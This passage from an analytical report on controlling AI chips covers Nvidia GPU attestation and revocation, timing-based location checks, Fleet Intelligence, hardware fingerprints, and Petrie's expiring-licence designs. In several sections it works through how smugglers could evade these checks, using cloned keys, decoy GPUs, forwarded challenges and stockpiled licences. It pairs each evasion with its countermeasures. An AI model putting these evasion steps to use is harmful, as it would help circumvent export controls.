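That is only advice, because nothing in this exchange can stop a GPU from computing. The operator can turn off Confidential Computing, as Nvidia did to get a baseline for speed tests in which the mode reduced throughput by 1 to 7.5%. The owner of a revoked GPU loses the customers and models that require attestation, but the GPU still works for everything else, and may run slightly faster if the owner turns the mode off.

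Revocation may also come too late for workloads that are already running. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, when a workload starts. If Nvidia revokes the GPU's certificate a day later, the workload can keep running, and the developer can't take back the decryption key it has already released.

Verifiers can save the status server's replies, which further delays revocation. The sample reply in Nvidia's documentation is valid for 24 hours, so a verifier that reused it could accept a revoked GPU for up to a day. A verifier can avoid this by including a random number in its query and requiring the same number in the reply. This isn't possible in an isolated data centre, for which Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores certificate statuses locally. A revocation then takes effect only after the stored copy is updated.

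A customer who doesn't want Nvidia to judge its own chips can use another company's verifier, but still depends on Nvidia. Intel offers one that can examine a GPU's evidence locally, but it still gets the certificate status from Nvidia.

How many GPUs a revocation affects depends on which certificate Nvidia revokes. The check fails if any certificate in the chain is revoked, so revoking one higher up would make every GPU below it fail. Nvidia might have to do that if the signing key behind an intermediate certificate leaked. Nvidia's certificate site has a page for reporting a compromise, but none of these documents describes Nvidia revoking a GPU because its key was copied.

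Honest owners have already had GPUs fail attestation for another reason. Nvidia can repair some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, after which they work normally. But the repair changes the GPU's measurements, and older drivers didn't recognise the new values. Nvidia explained in an advisory that the resulting failures were not a security problem. An operator who saw only the error might have thought they were, since the general troubleshooting guide says to replace a system whose measurements keep failing to match.

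### Locating a chip by its reply time

Attestation shows which key a chip used, but not where the chip is. To locate it, a server sends the GPU a fresh random challenge and times the signed reply. Transformer reports that this method has worked in a demonstration on H100s. GPS is a poor alternative because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

If a chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signals can't travel faster than light. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. If the GPU also spent 2 of the 10 milliseconds computing its signature, the limit falls to 800 km. A cautious verifier would still allow for 1,500 km, because a dishonest owner might have a radio link or a faster way to sign.

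An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the key is nearby, while a slow one might only mean that the network was busy.

How useful this is depends on local geography. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest. Hanoi is about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within one millisecond to rule out China, and the chip may take longer than that to sign. Several servers around a site can narrow the area. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 servers worldwide at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, which is cheap compared with the chips. Using existing cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did with Google's,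 might cost even less.

### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that estimates a GPU's location from the communication delay between it and Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said the software would be about as accurate as other internet-based services. That may be enough to suggest which country a GPU is in, but it is weaker evidence than a strict limit on distance.

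Nvidia's monitoring product is now called *Fleet Intelligence*. The customer installs a small program that sends Nvidia's cloud service data about each GPU, such as its temperature, power use and errors. Nvidia says the program is open source and can only read data, not change the machine. The service also attests GPUs daily or on demand and shows the customer the results. Attestation works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, even though Hopper GPUs also have identity keys.

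Fleet Intelligence can't switch off a GPU. Participation was also voluntary at first, and for that reason Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the software unlikely to do much against smuggling.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require *neocloud* providers (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The providers would use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the US Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the rule as covering only some overseas providers. Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

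The number is small compared with the estimate, mentioned earlier, that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips into China in two years. Nvidia didn't say how many of the 100,000 were Hopper GPUs, which the service can monitor but not attest. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia hadn't disclosed how it would enforce the rule or what penalties would apply. Nvidia also doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, published before the announcement.

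A customer who wants to keep buying GPUs has a reason to comply. In an interview for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), sales executive Richard Rudometkin said his company would install the tool if that helped it get approval to sell in Malaysia. He also complained that honest customers there, who had already passed background checks, now faced another layer of compliance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

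### How a copied key could show itself

Suppose someone copies the key of a GPU in Singapore and puts the copy in a machine in Frankfurt, about 10,000 km away. Servers in the two cities send a challenge to the GPU's identity at the same moment, and each gets a valid reply within 10 milliseconds. To reply that fast, a single chip would have to be within 1,500 km of both cities, which is impossible, so at least two devices hold the key.

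More generally, if the servers are a distance $D$ apart and the replies take $t_1$ and $t_2$ seconds, no single chip could have sent both when

$$\frac{c\,(t_1 + t_2)}{2} < D.$$

Here the left side is 3,000 km and the right side 10,000 km. The challenges don't have to be simultaneous. If the same identity answers from near Singapore and an hour later from near Frankfurt, nobody could have flown the chip between them in time.

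Someone has to compare the verifiers' records to notice that the same certificate is in use in two places. Nvidia could do this if both verifiers use its attestation service. A verifier that checks evidence locally may contact Nvidia only for the certificate's status. That query includes the certificate's identifier, so Nvidia could in principle still spot the duplicate, but a site that stores the replies rarely needs to query Nvidia. A clone in an isolated data centre might never be noticed.

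Finding two devices with the same key doesn't show which is the original. Revoking the certificate shuts out both, including the original, whose owner may be a victim. Nvidia could put the certificate on hold while an inspector visits the registered site, though the owner would still have to explain the warning to customers.

A counter could expose a clone without any location check. The GPU would add one to a stored number each time it attested and sign the new number. If a thief copied the key when the counter was at 500, the clone and the original would both sign 501 at their next attestations, and the repeated number would show that a copy exists. If the thief moved the clone's counter ahead to 900, the original's next number would be far lower than the clone's, which would also reveal the copy. Nvidia's service doesn't report such a counter in its results, so Nvidia would have to add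 one.

An inspection can reveal that a GPU is missing. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a news report that revealed Blackwell servers at a data centre in Shanghai. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. An inspector at the Malaysian site might have discovered earlier that they were missing.

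Inspectors don't need to look at every GPU. If a fraction $f$ of a large fleet is missing and they choose $k$ GPUs at random, the chance that at least one of those is missing is

$$1 - (1 - f)^k.$$

If 1% of the GPUs are missing, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding a gap. This assumes that the inspectors choose the GPUs themselves and can tell a registered GPU from a substitute. The check also covers only the day of the visit, so even an accurate count can't show where the GPUs go next. Tom's Hardware reported that Huang had said Nvidia "counted every one" of the GPUs belonging to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion. He later told the Senate committee that recent media reports had raised additional questions and that Nvidia would keep investigating.

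### Copies that stay hidden

Comparing replies or counters works only if both devices answer. If the copy answers only while the original is silent, a verifier sees one identity, in one place at a time, with its counters in order. Avoiding detection this way is easiest if the original never attests again. For example, someone might take over the identity of a GPU by copying its key just before its owner scraps it. Operators could prevent some of this by asking Nvidia to revoke the certificates of retired GPUs.

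Challenges at unpredictable times would make it harder for two working GPUs to share an identity, because the thief couldn't plan when each one should stay silent. Somebody would also have to follow up when a GPU doesn't answer. Large data centres always have some machines down for repair, so treating every missed reply as a sign of cloning would mean accusing many honest operators.

A smuggler who has extracted a GPU's key can hide most simply by leaving the copy in a cheap decoy at the registered site and shipping the GPU abroad. The smuggled GPU never has to attest, so neither a location check nor a counter would reveal anything unusual. Revocation wouldn't help either, since it doesn't stop the GPU from training a model without its certificate.

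Fleet Intelligence's other data is only a weak defence against this. The monitoring program runs on the owner's machine, so a determined owner could send it false temperature and power readings. The site's electricity use is harder to fake. The B300 GPUs in Nvidia's speed tests had a power limit of 1,100 watts, so a thousand of them at full load would use about 1.1 megawatts. A site that reported a thousand busy GPUs but drew far less power would look suspicious. The owner could avoid this by reporting that most of them were idle, but leaving a thousand expensive GPUs idle for months might also attract attention.

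### Recognising the hardware itself

The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose would avoid this problem. Manufacturing always leaves small physical differences between GPUs of the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already used tiny speed differences between the parts of a GPU to tell apart computers with the same hardware and software, as a way for websites to track people.

The newer method runs a race among the GPU's many small processors, which work in parallel. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on each processor reads a shared counter and adds one to it. The number a thread reads shows how early it arrived, and the order of arrival differs from one GPU to another. The results of many rounds form the fingerprint.

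In a toy version with four processors, suppose that GPU 1 has the registered fingerprint (0, 2, 1, 3) and GPU 2 has (3, 1, 2, 0). A later run on an unknown GPU gives (0, 3, 1, 2). To compare fingerprints, Tee and Happel add up the differences in each position. The distance to GPU 1 is

$$|0-0| + |3-2| + |1-1| + |2-3| = 2,$$

while the distance to GPU 2 is 8, so the unknown GPU is probably GPU 1. The match needn't be exact, because the same GPU gives slightly different results each time.

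If the fingerprint were always the same, an owner could record it once and replay it. Each challenge therefore contains a *seed*, a number that determines which threads race and how long they wait before they start. A different seed gives a different fingerprint. The manufacturer runs a set of secret seeds on every GPU before selling it and stores the fingerprints. Later, a server sends an unused seed, compares the GPU's fingerprint with the stored one, and times the reply as in an ordinary location check.

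Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s. They ran two seeds ten times on each GPU, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the registered fingerprints and the other two as later checks. A single check identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two checks raised the rate to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

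The paper presents this as a proof of concept, and it is promising because it needs no new hardware. But the method has to tell apart only 276 pairs among 24 GPUs, compared with about five billion among 100,000. If single checks went wrong 1.2% of the time, daily checks on 100,000 GPUs would also produce about 1,200 false alarms a day. The tests with two checks had no errors, but the confidence interval still includes an error rate of 1.5%.

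The experiment also differed slightly from the location check a regulator would run. It picked the closest match among GPUs that were all registered, so there was always a match. In a location check, the server would instead compare the fingerprint with that of the one GPU expected to answer, and accept it if it was close enough. The cut-off would have to be strict enough to reject an unregistered GPU, yet loose enough to accept the right one even when its fingerprint varied more than usual. Tee and Happel's graph shows that fingerprints from the same GPU generally stay close together but occasionally vary a lot.

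Nobody yet knows how stable the fingerprints are over a GPU's life. Tee and Happel say later work should test them after transport, after power cycles and at different temperatures. Repairs may also affect the fingerprints. Switching off a memory channel made genuine Hopper GPUs fail ordinary attestation, and it might also change the result of a race that depends on memory.

### How far fingerprints could replace keys

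Fingerprints would require more preparation than keys. A key can sign any number of fresh challenges, but with fingerprints the manufacturer has to record the answer to every seed in advance. Checking a GPU daily for five years would take 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, recording the answers would take nearly 12 hours per GPU before it could be sold. A weekly check would need less than two hours of recording, which seems more practical. For GPUs already in use, somebody would first have to confirm their identity on site.

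The stored answers also have to stay secret, unlike a list of public keys, because a thief who copies the unused seeds and their fingerprints can program a decoy to give the right answers. Fingerprints resemble symmetric encryption in this respect.

A fingerprint may show which GPU ran a calculation, but unlike a key, it doesn't show that the GPU runs approved firmware or let the developer encrypt a model for that GPU alone. It is more likely to be added to attestation as a second check that a machine with only a copied key would fail.

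This second check is secure only if an attacker can't imitate a GPU's race in software. Tee and Happel acknowledge that nobody has shown such imitation to be impossible, and that showing this would take repeated attempts to break the method. They suggest developing many fingerprinting methods and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who has learned to imitate the known ones could still fail the next challenge.

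### Passing on the answers of a genuine chip

An owner can forward the challenge to a genuine GPU in another machine and return its answer, which may make it unnecessary to copy or imitate anything. The signature or fingerprint is then real, but it doesn't come from the machine under test.

For keys, timing the replies is a good defence against this. Suppose a smuggler moves a GPU 4,000 km from its registered site but hasn't extracted its key. A machine at the site can forward each challenge to the GPU, but the round trip through fibre adds at least 40 milliseconds. If the server requires a reply within 10 milliseconds, the GPU fails the check.

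With fingerprints, the same 40 milliseconds is 1.4% of a 2.9-second run. To notice the delay, the server has to know how long the calculation should take on that GPU to within about 1%. Tee and Happel warn that an owner could hide the delay from extra distance within normal variation in running time, or gain time by running the GPU faster than its rated speed. Finishing 5% early would save 145 milliseconds, enough for a round trip through fibre to a GPU about 14,500 km away. Tee and Happel don't report how much the running time varied in their tests.

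Using both methods doesn't fully solve the problem, because an owner with a copied key could have the decoy sign the quick challenge on the spot and forward the fingerprint challenge to the real GPU abroad. Using both is still better than relying on a key alone, because the smuggled GPU would have to stay online and interrupt its work for each check, and its internet traffic might give investigators a lead. A fingerprint that took a few milliseconds would help much more, if anyone could make one reliable enough.

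Forwarding also matters to a developer who doesn't care where the GPU is, because a genuine GPU could answer the developer's challenge while the work ran on another machine. TEE.fail exploited a gap of this kind between the GPU's attestation and the customer's virtual machine. When a GPU identifies itself with a key, the standard remedy is for it to create a new key pair for each session and include the public key in its signed report, so that only that GPU can decrypt what the developer sends next. This remedy isn't available for a fingerprint, which has no place to put a session key. It also fails once someone has copied the identity key, because whoever holds the copy can sign a report containing their own session key.

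Most of these difficulties arise because the verifier is far from the chip. An inspector at the site could disconnect a GPU from the network, attach it to a trusted computer and run the fingerprint there. Nobody could forward the challenge, and the exact running time would hardly matter. Running the fingerprint twice on each of 300 GPUs would take about half an hour of computing, though handling the GPUs would take much longer. If the fingerprints still work at that scale, the inspector could detect a decoy that had passed every remote check.

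## Chip licences that expire: renewal in place of revocation

Revoking a smuggled Nvidia GPU's certificate doesn't stop the GPU from training models. A GPU that needed a current licence to compute would stop when its licences ran out, even if nobody had found it. James Petrie, a researcher on hardware controls for AI, has published two designs for such chips. A manufacturer could add one of them to existing chips with a firmware update. The other would build the licence check into thousands of places on each new chip.

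### A licence measured in clock cycles

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out to describe the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver quickly. The regulator signs a small file for each chip, containing the chip's device ID, a licence ID and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's sample licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles. On a chip running at 1.7 GHz, a plausible speed for a data-centre GPU, it would last

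$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.7 \times 10^9 \times 86{,}400} \approx 6.8 \text{ days}.$$

The mechanism goes by the name *offline licensing*, since the chip needs no network connection to check a licence.

The chip checks the signature and the two IDs as chip 1041 did in the earlier example. The firmware that does this must carry the manufacturer's signature, and it contains the regulator's public key. The chip permanently records a licence's ID before adding its allowance to the meter, so an owner can't reuse the licence by cutting the power between the two steps. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence in its memory. If it finds none, it stays halted until the owner supplies one.

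Petrie chose clock cycles because they track running time closely and every chip can count them. A chip may also have several clocks, and a mismatch between them would suggest tampering. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could meter, including energy use and how much data it exchanges with other chips. A limit on data exchange would mainly restrict training runs spread over many chips. Petrie only wanted to switch chips on or off, and clock cycles are enough for that. Running a chip at half speed makes its licence last twice as long but allows no extra computation.

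Under this design, a chip loses whatever remained on its meter when the power goes off, because keeping the figure would require permanent memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't. An operator who had to restart chips every day would use up a week-long licence every day.

A chip can also record only a limited number of licences. Petrie suggests recording them in fuses, microscopic links that a chip can burn but never restore, so that the owner can't reset the count. He thinks an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence used one bit and lasted 6.8 days, 100 bits would last less than two years. For 100 bits to last five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days.

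### Refusing a licence instead of listing a chip

Revoking a disc player, a phone or an Intel processor requires distributing information about which devices to exclude. With expiring licences, the regulator can keep its list of refused chips to itself and stop signing licences for them. Other chips don't have to download the list or prove that they aren't on it, as chips had to under EPID.

In exchange, the regulator has to keep renewing the licence of every honest chip. For 4.2 million chips, the number in the earlier disc example, licences lasting 6.8 days would require about seven signatures a second on average, even if the regulator never refused a renewal. A single server could produce them, but keeping accurate records of who owns each chip would probably be more work.

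Refusal also takes time to work. Suppose each licence lasts $T$ days and the regulator decides to refuse a chip at a random moment. The chip has somewhere between 0 and $T$ days left on its current licence, so it keeps running for $T/2$ days on average and $T$ days at most. If the owner has stored $S$ unused licences, the chip can work through those as well:

$$ST \le \text{delay} \le (S+1)T.$$

The average is then $(S + \tfrac{1}{2})T$. With Petrie's sample licence and no others stored, a chip that is refused renewal runs for 3.4 days on average and 6.8 at most. With ten stored, it could run for up to 75 days, long enough for a serious training run. The sample licence also carries no calendar date, so an owner who expected a refusal could save licences and use them a year later. An expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't reset.

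To counter stockpiling, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after the chip sends a signed report showing that it has used its earlier ones. If the regulator never allowed more than one spare licence, the delay would be at most $2T$, or 13.6 days for the sample licence.

Some stockpiling is useful, however, because a chip can't distinguish a refusal from a server outage. With $S$ spare licences of $T$ days each, every honest chip survives an outage of $ST$ days, while a refused chip can run for up to $(S+1)T$ days. The difference is one licence period, $T$ days, so a regulator who wants chips to survive an outage of a given length does better with several short licences than with one long one.

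| Licence length | Spare licences | Outage that every chip survives | Longest run after refusal | Licences used in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 | 7 days | 14 days | 261 |
| 3.5 days | 2 | 7 days | 10.5 days | 522 |
| 1 day | 7 | 7 days | 8 days | 1,826 |

A chip with a hundred spare fuse bits could not record enough licences for any of these schedules, so short licences would probably require new hardware.

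Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a licence would fall back to 1% of its normal performance instead of halting completely. Ten thousand smuggled chips would then do the work of 100, and an honest operator whose renewal had failed could still run some diagnostics.

Shorter licences help only once the regulator knows which chips to refuse. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, note that investigators in recent US smuggling cases reconstructed events from shipping and payment records months or years later. A smuggler with a front company could file false applications and renew the licences throughout that time. If the regulator took a year to find out, replacing weekly licences with daily ones would shorten the smuggler's use of the chips by less than 2%. Repeated applications do at least give investigators a record to examine,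 and Petrie points out that an inspector who found chips missing could have the licences for those chips stopped.

### Thousands of checks on every chip

Under the firmware design, a single mechanism halts the chip, so anyone who defeats it can run the whole chip without a licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called *security blocks*, across each chip. Each block does a minor but necessary job, such as addition or routing data, and stops when its own allowance reaches zero. To run the chip without licences, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuitry around them.

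Each block generates a 128-bit random number, or *nonce*. The chip collects these numbers, its owner sends them to the authority, and the authority signs a licence for each one. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, confirms that the licence was issued for its current nonce, and adds to its allowance. An old licence fails because it was issued for an earlier nonce, so the block doesn't need a permanent record of the licences it has used.

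This depends on the nonces never repeating. Petrie estimates that the authority would issue $36 \times 10^{12}$ licences over five years, which gives a new nonce a chance of about $10^{-25}$ of matching an earlier one. The factors he lists actually multiply to a tenth of that total:

$$10^3 \text{ blocks} \times 10^6 \text{ chips} \times 2 \text{ a day} \times 1{,}825 \text{ days} = 3.65 \times 10^{12}.$$

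Petrie's total corresponds to 10,000 blocks per chip, although his list gives 1,000. His conclusion still holds, since the smaller total only lowers the chance to about $10^{-26}$. Even with the larger total, the chance that any two nonces match is about two in a trillion. A faulty random number generator would be a more realistic cause of repeats. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and adding some blocks that use a block number and a rising counter instead of a random nonce.

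The blocks take up very little of the chip. Checking a signature requires roughly 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows about 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. He concedes that adding the blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate owners from using their chips.

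Signing the licences could be a bigger burden. If 4.2 million chips had 10,000 blocks each and renewed every 6.8 days, the authority would have to produce about 71,000 signatures a second instead of seven. One signature could perhaps cover all of a chip's nonces, but each block would then need extra circuitry to check that its nonce was included.

### Sharing a licence, and sharing a request

Pay-television pirates could forward one control word to thousands of receivers because every receiver used the same one. A forwarded chip licence would not work on another chip. In the firmware design, the licence names a single device, and in the embedded design, it is issued in response to a number that only one block generated. The chip's main licence check also contains no secret that someone could copy into a clone, because it uses only the authority's public key.

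The request for a licence is easier to misuse. A nonce is a random number that doesn't show which chip generated it, so a lawful customer could submit nonces from smuggled chips and pass the signed licences back to the smuggler. Petrie treats the authority's decisions as outside the scope of his paper. The authority could refuse to sign for more chips than a customer has registered, which would limit how many chips ran but not which ones. To tie a request to a particular chip, the chip would have to sign it with its own key, and the design would then have to protect a secret after all. The firmware design handles this better because each application includes a device ID that the regulator could compare with the manufacturer's sales records.

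A licence also applies to a chip rather than to its user. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese firms rent computing power from overseas data centres instead of buying Nvidia chips. The chips in those data centres could hold valid licences.

### Isolated sites and power cuts

The firmware design suits isolated data centres fairly well. Device IDs don't change, so the owner can send them to the regulator once, by email if necessary, and bring the licences in on a drive. If the regulator also wanted proof that the chips had used their earlier licences, some data would have to leave the site at each renewal.

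The embedded design always needs fresh nonces to leave the site. Petrie estimates about 10 kB of them per chip and acknowledges that this may raise fears of stolen data. His estimate is consistent with roughly a thousand blocks per chip, but 10,000 blocks with 128-bit nonces would produce 160 kB. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would send out 16 GB of random-looking data at every renewal, and the site's security staff couldn't tell from inspecting it whether anything was hidden inside. A developer who had isolated a cluster to protect a model's weights might well refuse to let that data out.

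Power cuts also cause more trouble for the embedded design than for the firmware design. Petrie recommends licences that last for days in case the connection to the authority fails, which leaves time to send the nonces by satellite or carry them on a drive. But a power cut resets every block's allowance to zero. A site that lost both its power and its connection would have no working chips until it had sent out new nonces and received new licences, even if it had renewed every licence that morning. Under the firmware design, the same chips could load a spare licence and keep working.

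### Leases that depend on location

*5G CATS* proposes letting a chip run only while it keeps passing location checks. The chip's package would contain a 5G radio, and a verifier would send it challenges through a base station at a known site. Each correct and prompt reply would allow the chip to run for a short period, which Rajaraman and colleagues call an *execution lease*. The chip would halt when its lease ran out and resume when it next passed a check.

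Their design modifies an earlier one, PowerCATS, which erased the chip's key after a failed check so that the chip could never start again. This would be harsh on honest owners, because network delays vary. Rajaraman and colleagues set the time limit so that 99.9% of honest replies arrive in time. An honest chip's chance of passing $n$ checks in a row is then

$$0.999^n,$$

which falls to one half after 693 checks. If the verifier checked every hour, an honest chip would have an even chance of losing its key for good within 29 days. With leases, the same mistake costs the owner a pause.

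Even a pause matters in a large cluster, because a large training run can stall when a single chip drops out. If each lease lasted only until the next check, about 100 chips in a cluster of 100,000 would fail each check and halt until the following one. Rajaraman and colleagues leave the lease length to whoever deploys the system. A lease covering three checks would halt an honest chip only after three failures in a row. If failures were independent, this would happen to one chip in the cluster about once every 10,000 checks. But one base station might serve thousands of chips, and a fault there could halt them all together.

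A smuggler might pass some of the checks by forwarding challenges to a chip only moderately far away, and so get enough leases to keep computing part of the time. The verifier also counts failures, and flags any chip with nine or more in its last 1,000 checks. A compliant chip averages one failure per 1,000 checks, and its chance of reaching nine is about one in a million.

In simulations with a low-delay type of 5G connection, the verifier rejected every reply sent through 300 km of extra fibre. The simulations had one chip per base station and left out some of the protocol's features, including the comparison of the chip's report with the phone company's records. Rajaraman and colleagues also assume that the owner can't tamper with the package.

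### When the check no longer works

All of these designs rely on the chip to stop itself when its licence expires, so withholding renewal will stop a diverted chip unless its owner has defeated the licence check.

Petrie acknowledges that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attacks, though he thinks they may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A flaw in the firmware would be cheaper to exploit widely. The manufacturer can fix it and use a counter on the chip to block older versions, but the counter only advances when the owner installs the update, so a chip that never receives it can run the flawed version indefinitely. The regulator could refuse licences to chips that hadn't updated, which would put pressure on honest owners, but anyone already exploiting the flaw would no longer need licences.

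The regulator might notice that a chip had stopped requesting licences. The chip could be broken, in storage or running without them, and an inspector could find out which. To avoid the inspection, an owner could keep requesting licences that the chip didn't need.

The embedded design makes a physical attack much harder to complete. Suppose an attacker can disable any one block cleanly 99.9% of the time. If the chip needs all 10,000 blocks, the chance of freeing it is

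$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.005\%.$$

This assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. A logical flaw in the blocks' shared design could let the attacker bypass all of them at once, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that resist attacks by quantum computers and some that use no cryptography.

A block of the last kind would hold 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows. Each request would list 50 of them, and the licence would have to contain their correct values. A hundred licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits, so someone who had kept every old licence would know about half the answer to a new request. Guessing the other 25 bits could take $2^{25}$ attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second. These blocks store secrets, but if every block's bits are different, copying one block's bits unlocks only that block.

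*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie co-wrote, instead proposes concentrating the protection in one tamper-proof enclosure, which would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second processor that could enforce rules on the chip. Ansari considers an enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but also a single point of failure.

How much protection is enough depends on the owner. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion that tries to unlock more than 10,000 chips. He treats defending against a government that works openly on chips in its possession as a more ambitious goal. O'Gara and colleagues similarly distinguish owners who will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery from owners who don't mind being caught. Ansari argues that hardware controls should aim to make tampering detectable, as nuclear safeguards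 do, rather than impossible. That standard seems reasonable for owners who fear discovery, but it would do little about an owner who refused to admit inspectors, who would also have years to work on the chips.

### Theft of the issuer's key

The worst failure for a licensing scheme is theft of the authority's private signing key, because the thief can license chips without tampering with them and the authority can no longer stop a chip by refusing to license it. Nvidia objects in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that kill switches create single points of failure, and the signing key is a clear example.

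The two designs differ in how well they could recover from the theft of a signing key. The firmware design keeps the authority's public key in the firmware, so the manufacturer could replace it with an update, though owners using forged licences would have no reason to install one. The embedded design builds the public key into the circuit. Petrie chose this so that nobody could alter the key after manufacture, but it also means that a stolen signing key would work on those chips for as long as they are in use.

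Under the firmware design, the manufacturer's own signing key is just as dangerous. A thief or an employee could use it to approve firmware with no licence check, and an employee could also add a hidden flaw to an official release.

Petrie's first defence is to require several signers. Suppose three regulators each hold a key, and each key has an independent 1% chance of theft. If a licence needs any two signatures, a thief has about a 0.03% chance of being able to forge one. If it needs all three, the chance falls to one in a million. But a higher threshold makes it easier to lose the ability to issue licences. Petrie warns that if someone destroyed the keys for good, the chips would be permanently disabled. If each key also had a 1% chance of destruction, a scheme that needed all three would have about a 3% chance of failing, compared with 0.03% for one that needed any two. Backups in different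 places reduce that risk, though each is another copy to guard.

His second defence is to use a different signing key for each batch of chips. If 4.2 million chips came in batches of 100,000, one stolen key would expose about 2% of them. Android's batch keys were riskier because every phone in a batch contained the private key, whereas these chips contain only the public key. The authority would lose most of this protection if it kept all 42 private keys in the same machine.

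Short licences make both defences harder to use. A key that signs several times a second has to be in a machine that is always running, so it can't stay in a vault as a key used a few times a year can. At 71,000 signatures a second, the authority would probably need many such machines. With several signers, each would also have to handle that load and stay online, or honest chips would stop.

The authority might not discover a theft for a long time, since chips check forged licences offline. In the firmware design, the licence IDs could reveal the theft. If the regulator had issued 40 licences to a chip and the chip reported that it had used licence 55, someone else must have signed at least one of its licences. A forger could avoid detection by signing one licence with a very large allowance. Petrie's chips would check that an allowance is reasonable, and a strict upper limit would force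 the forger to use more licence IDs.

According to *Resourced Authority* (2026), authority over the chips lies with whoever holds the signing key, so choosing the holder is a political decision as well as a technical one.

### What exists so far

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept of the firmware design in three months and a more robust version in six, and deploy it within a year. He based this partly on Nvidia's public documents, which suggest that the H100 already checks its firmware and blocks older versions. The documents don't show how much secure memory is free for recording licences.

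Two years later, Ansari still rated both off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as needing research and development, a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The closest product on sale is Intel On Demand, a system of paid licences for extra processor functions.

Newer work has tested parts of the idea. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, designed a circuit that shuts down or slows a GPU when it receives an authenticated signal, and verified the design in hardware description code, the stage before manufacture. That circuit acts only on command, whereas Petrie's blocks stop unless they receive permission to continue. *WADJET* (2026) reports experiments on authorising whole jobs for an accelerator built on a reprogrammable chip, rather than licensing the chip itself.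 *5G CATS* exists only in simulation. Nvidia's new requirement for some foreign cloud providers, which The Standard also describes, involves tracking chips, not licensing them.

CNAS estimated that developing the hardware would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites another four years before enough chips in use would have it. If a leading manufacturer started at the end of 2026, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. O'Gara and colleagues warn that chips without such mechanisms are accumulating in the meantime. The firmware design could cover some of those chips, but only if their owners installed the update.

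## Web certificates: what it costs to cut off legitimate holders

Nobody has yet cut off a large number of AI chips by mistake, so the harm it would cause can only be estimated. The best records for doing this come from the web, where the companies that certify websites sometimes have to revoke thousands or millions of certificates at once and are required to explain publicly what went wrong.

A *certificate authority* (CA) checks that an applicant controls a domain name, then signs the website's certificate. Browsers check this certificate before they open an encrypted connection. CAs and browser makers set the rules by vote in the CA/Browser Forum, and browser makers can stop trusting a CA that breaks them. For some faults, a CA must revoke the certificate within 24 hours, even if nobody has stolen a key.

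### A missing underscore

DigiCert, one of these authorities, lets customers prove that they control a domain by adding a random value to its public records. In one version of this test, the value must begin with an underscore so that it can never match a real web address. DigiCert (2024) explained that a software overhaul it began in 2019 had dropped the underscore in about 0.4% of the relevant validations. The random value was so long that its chance of matching any particular address was less than one in $10^{45}$. But the rules make no exception for harmless errors, so DigiCert announced that it would revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours.

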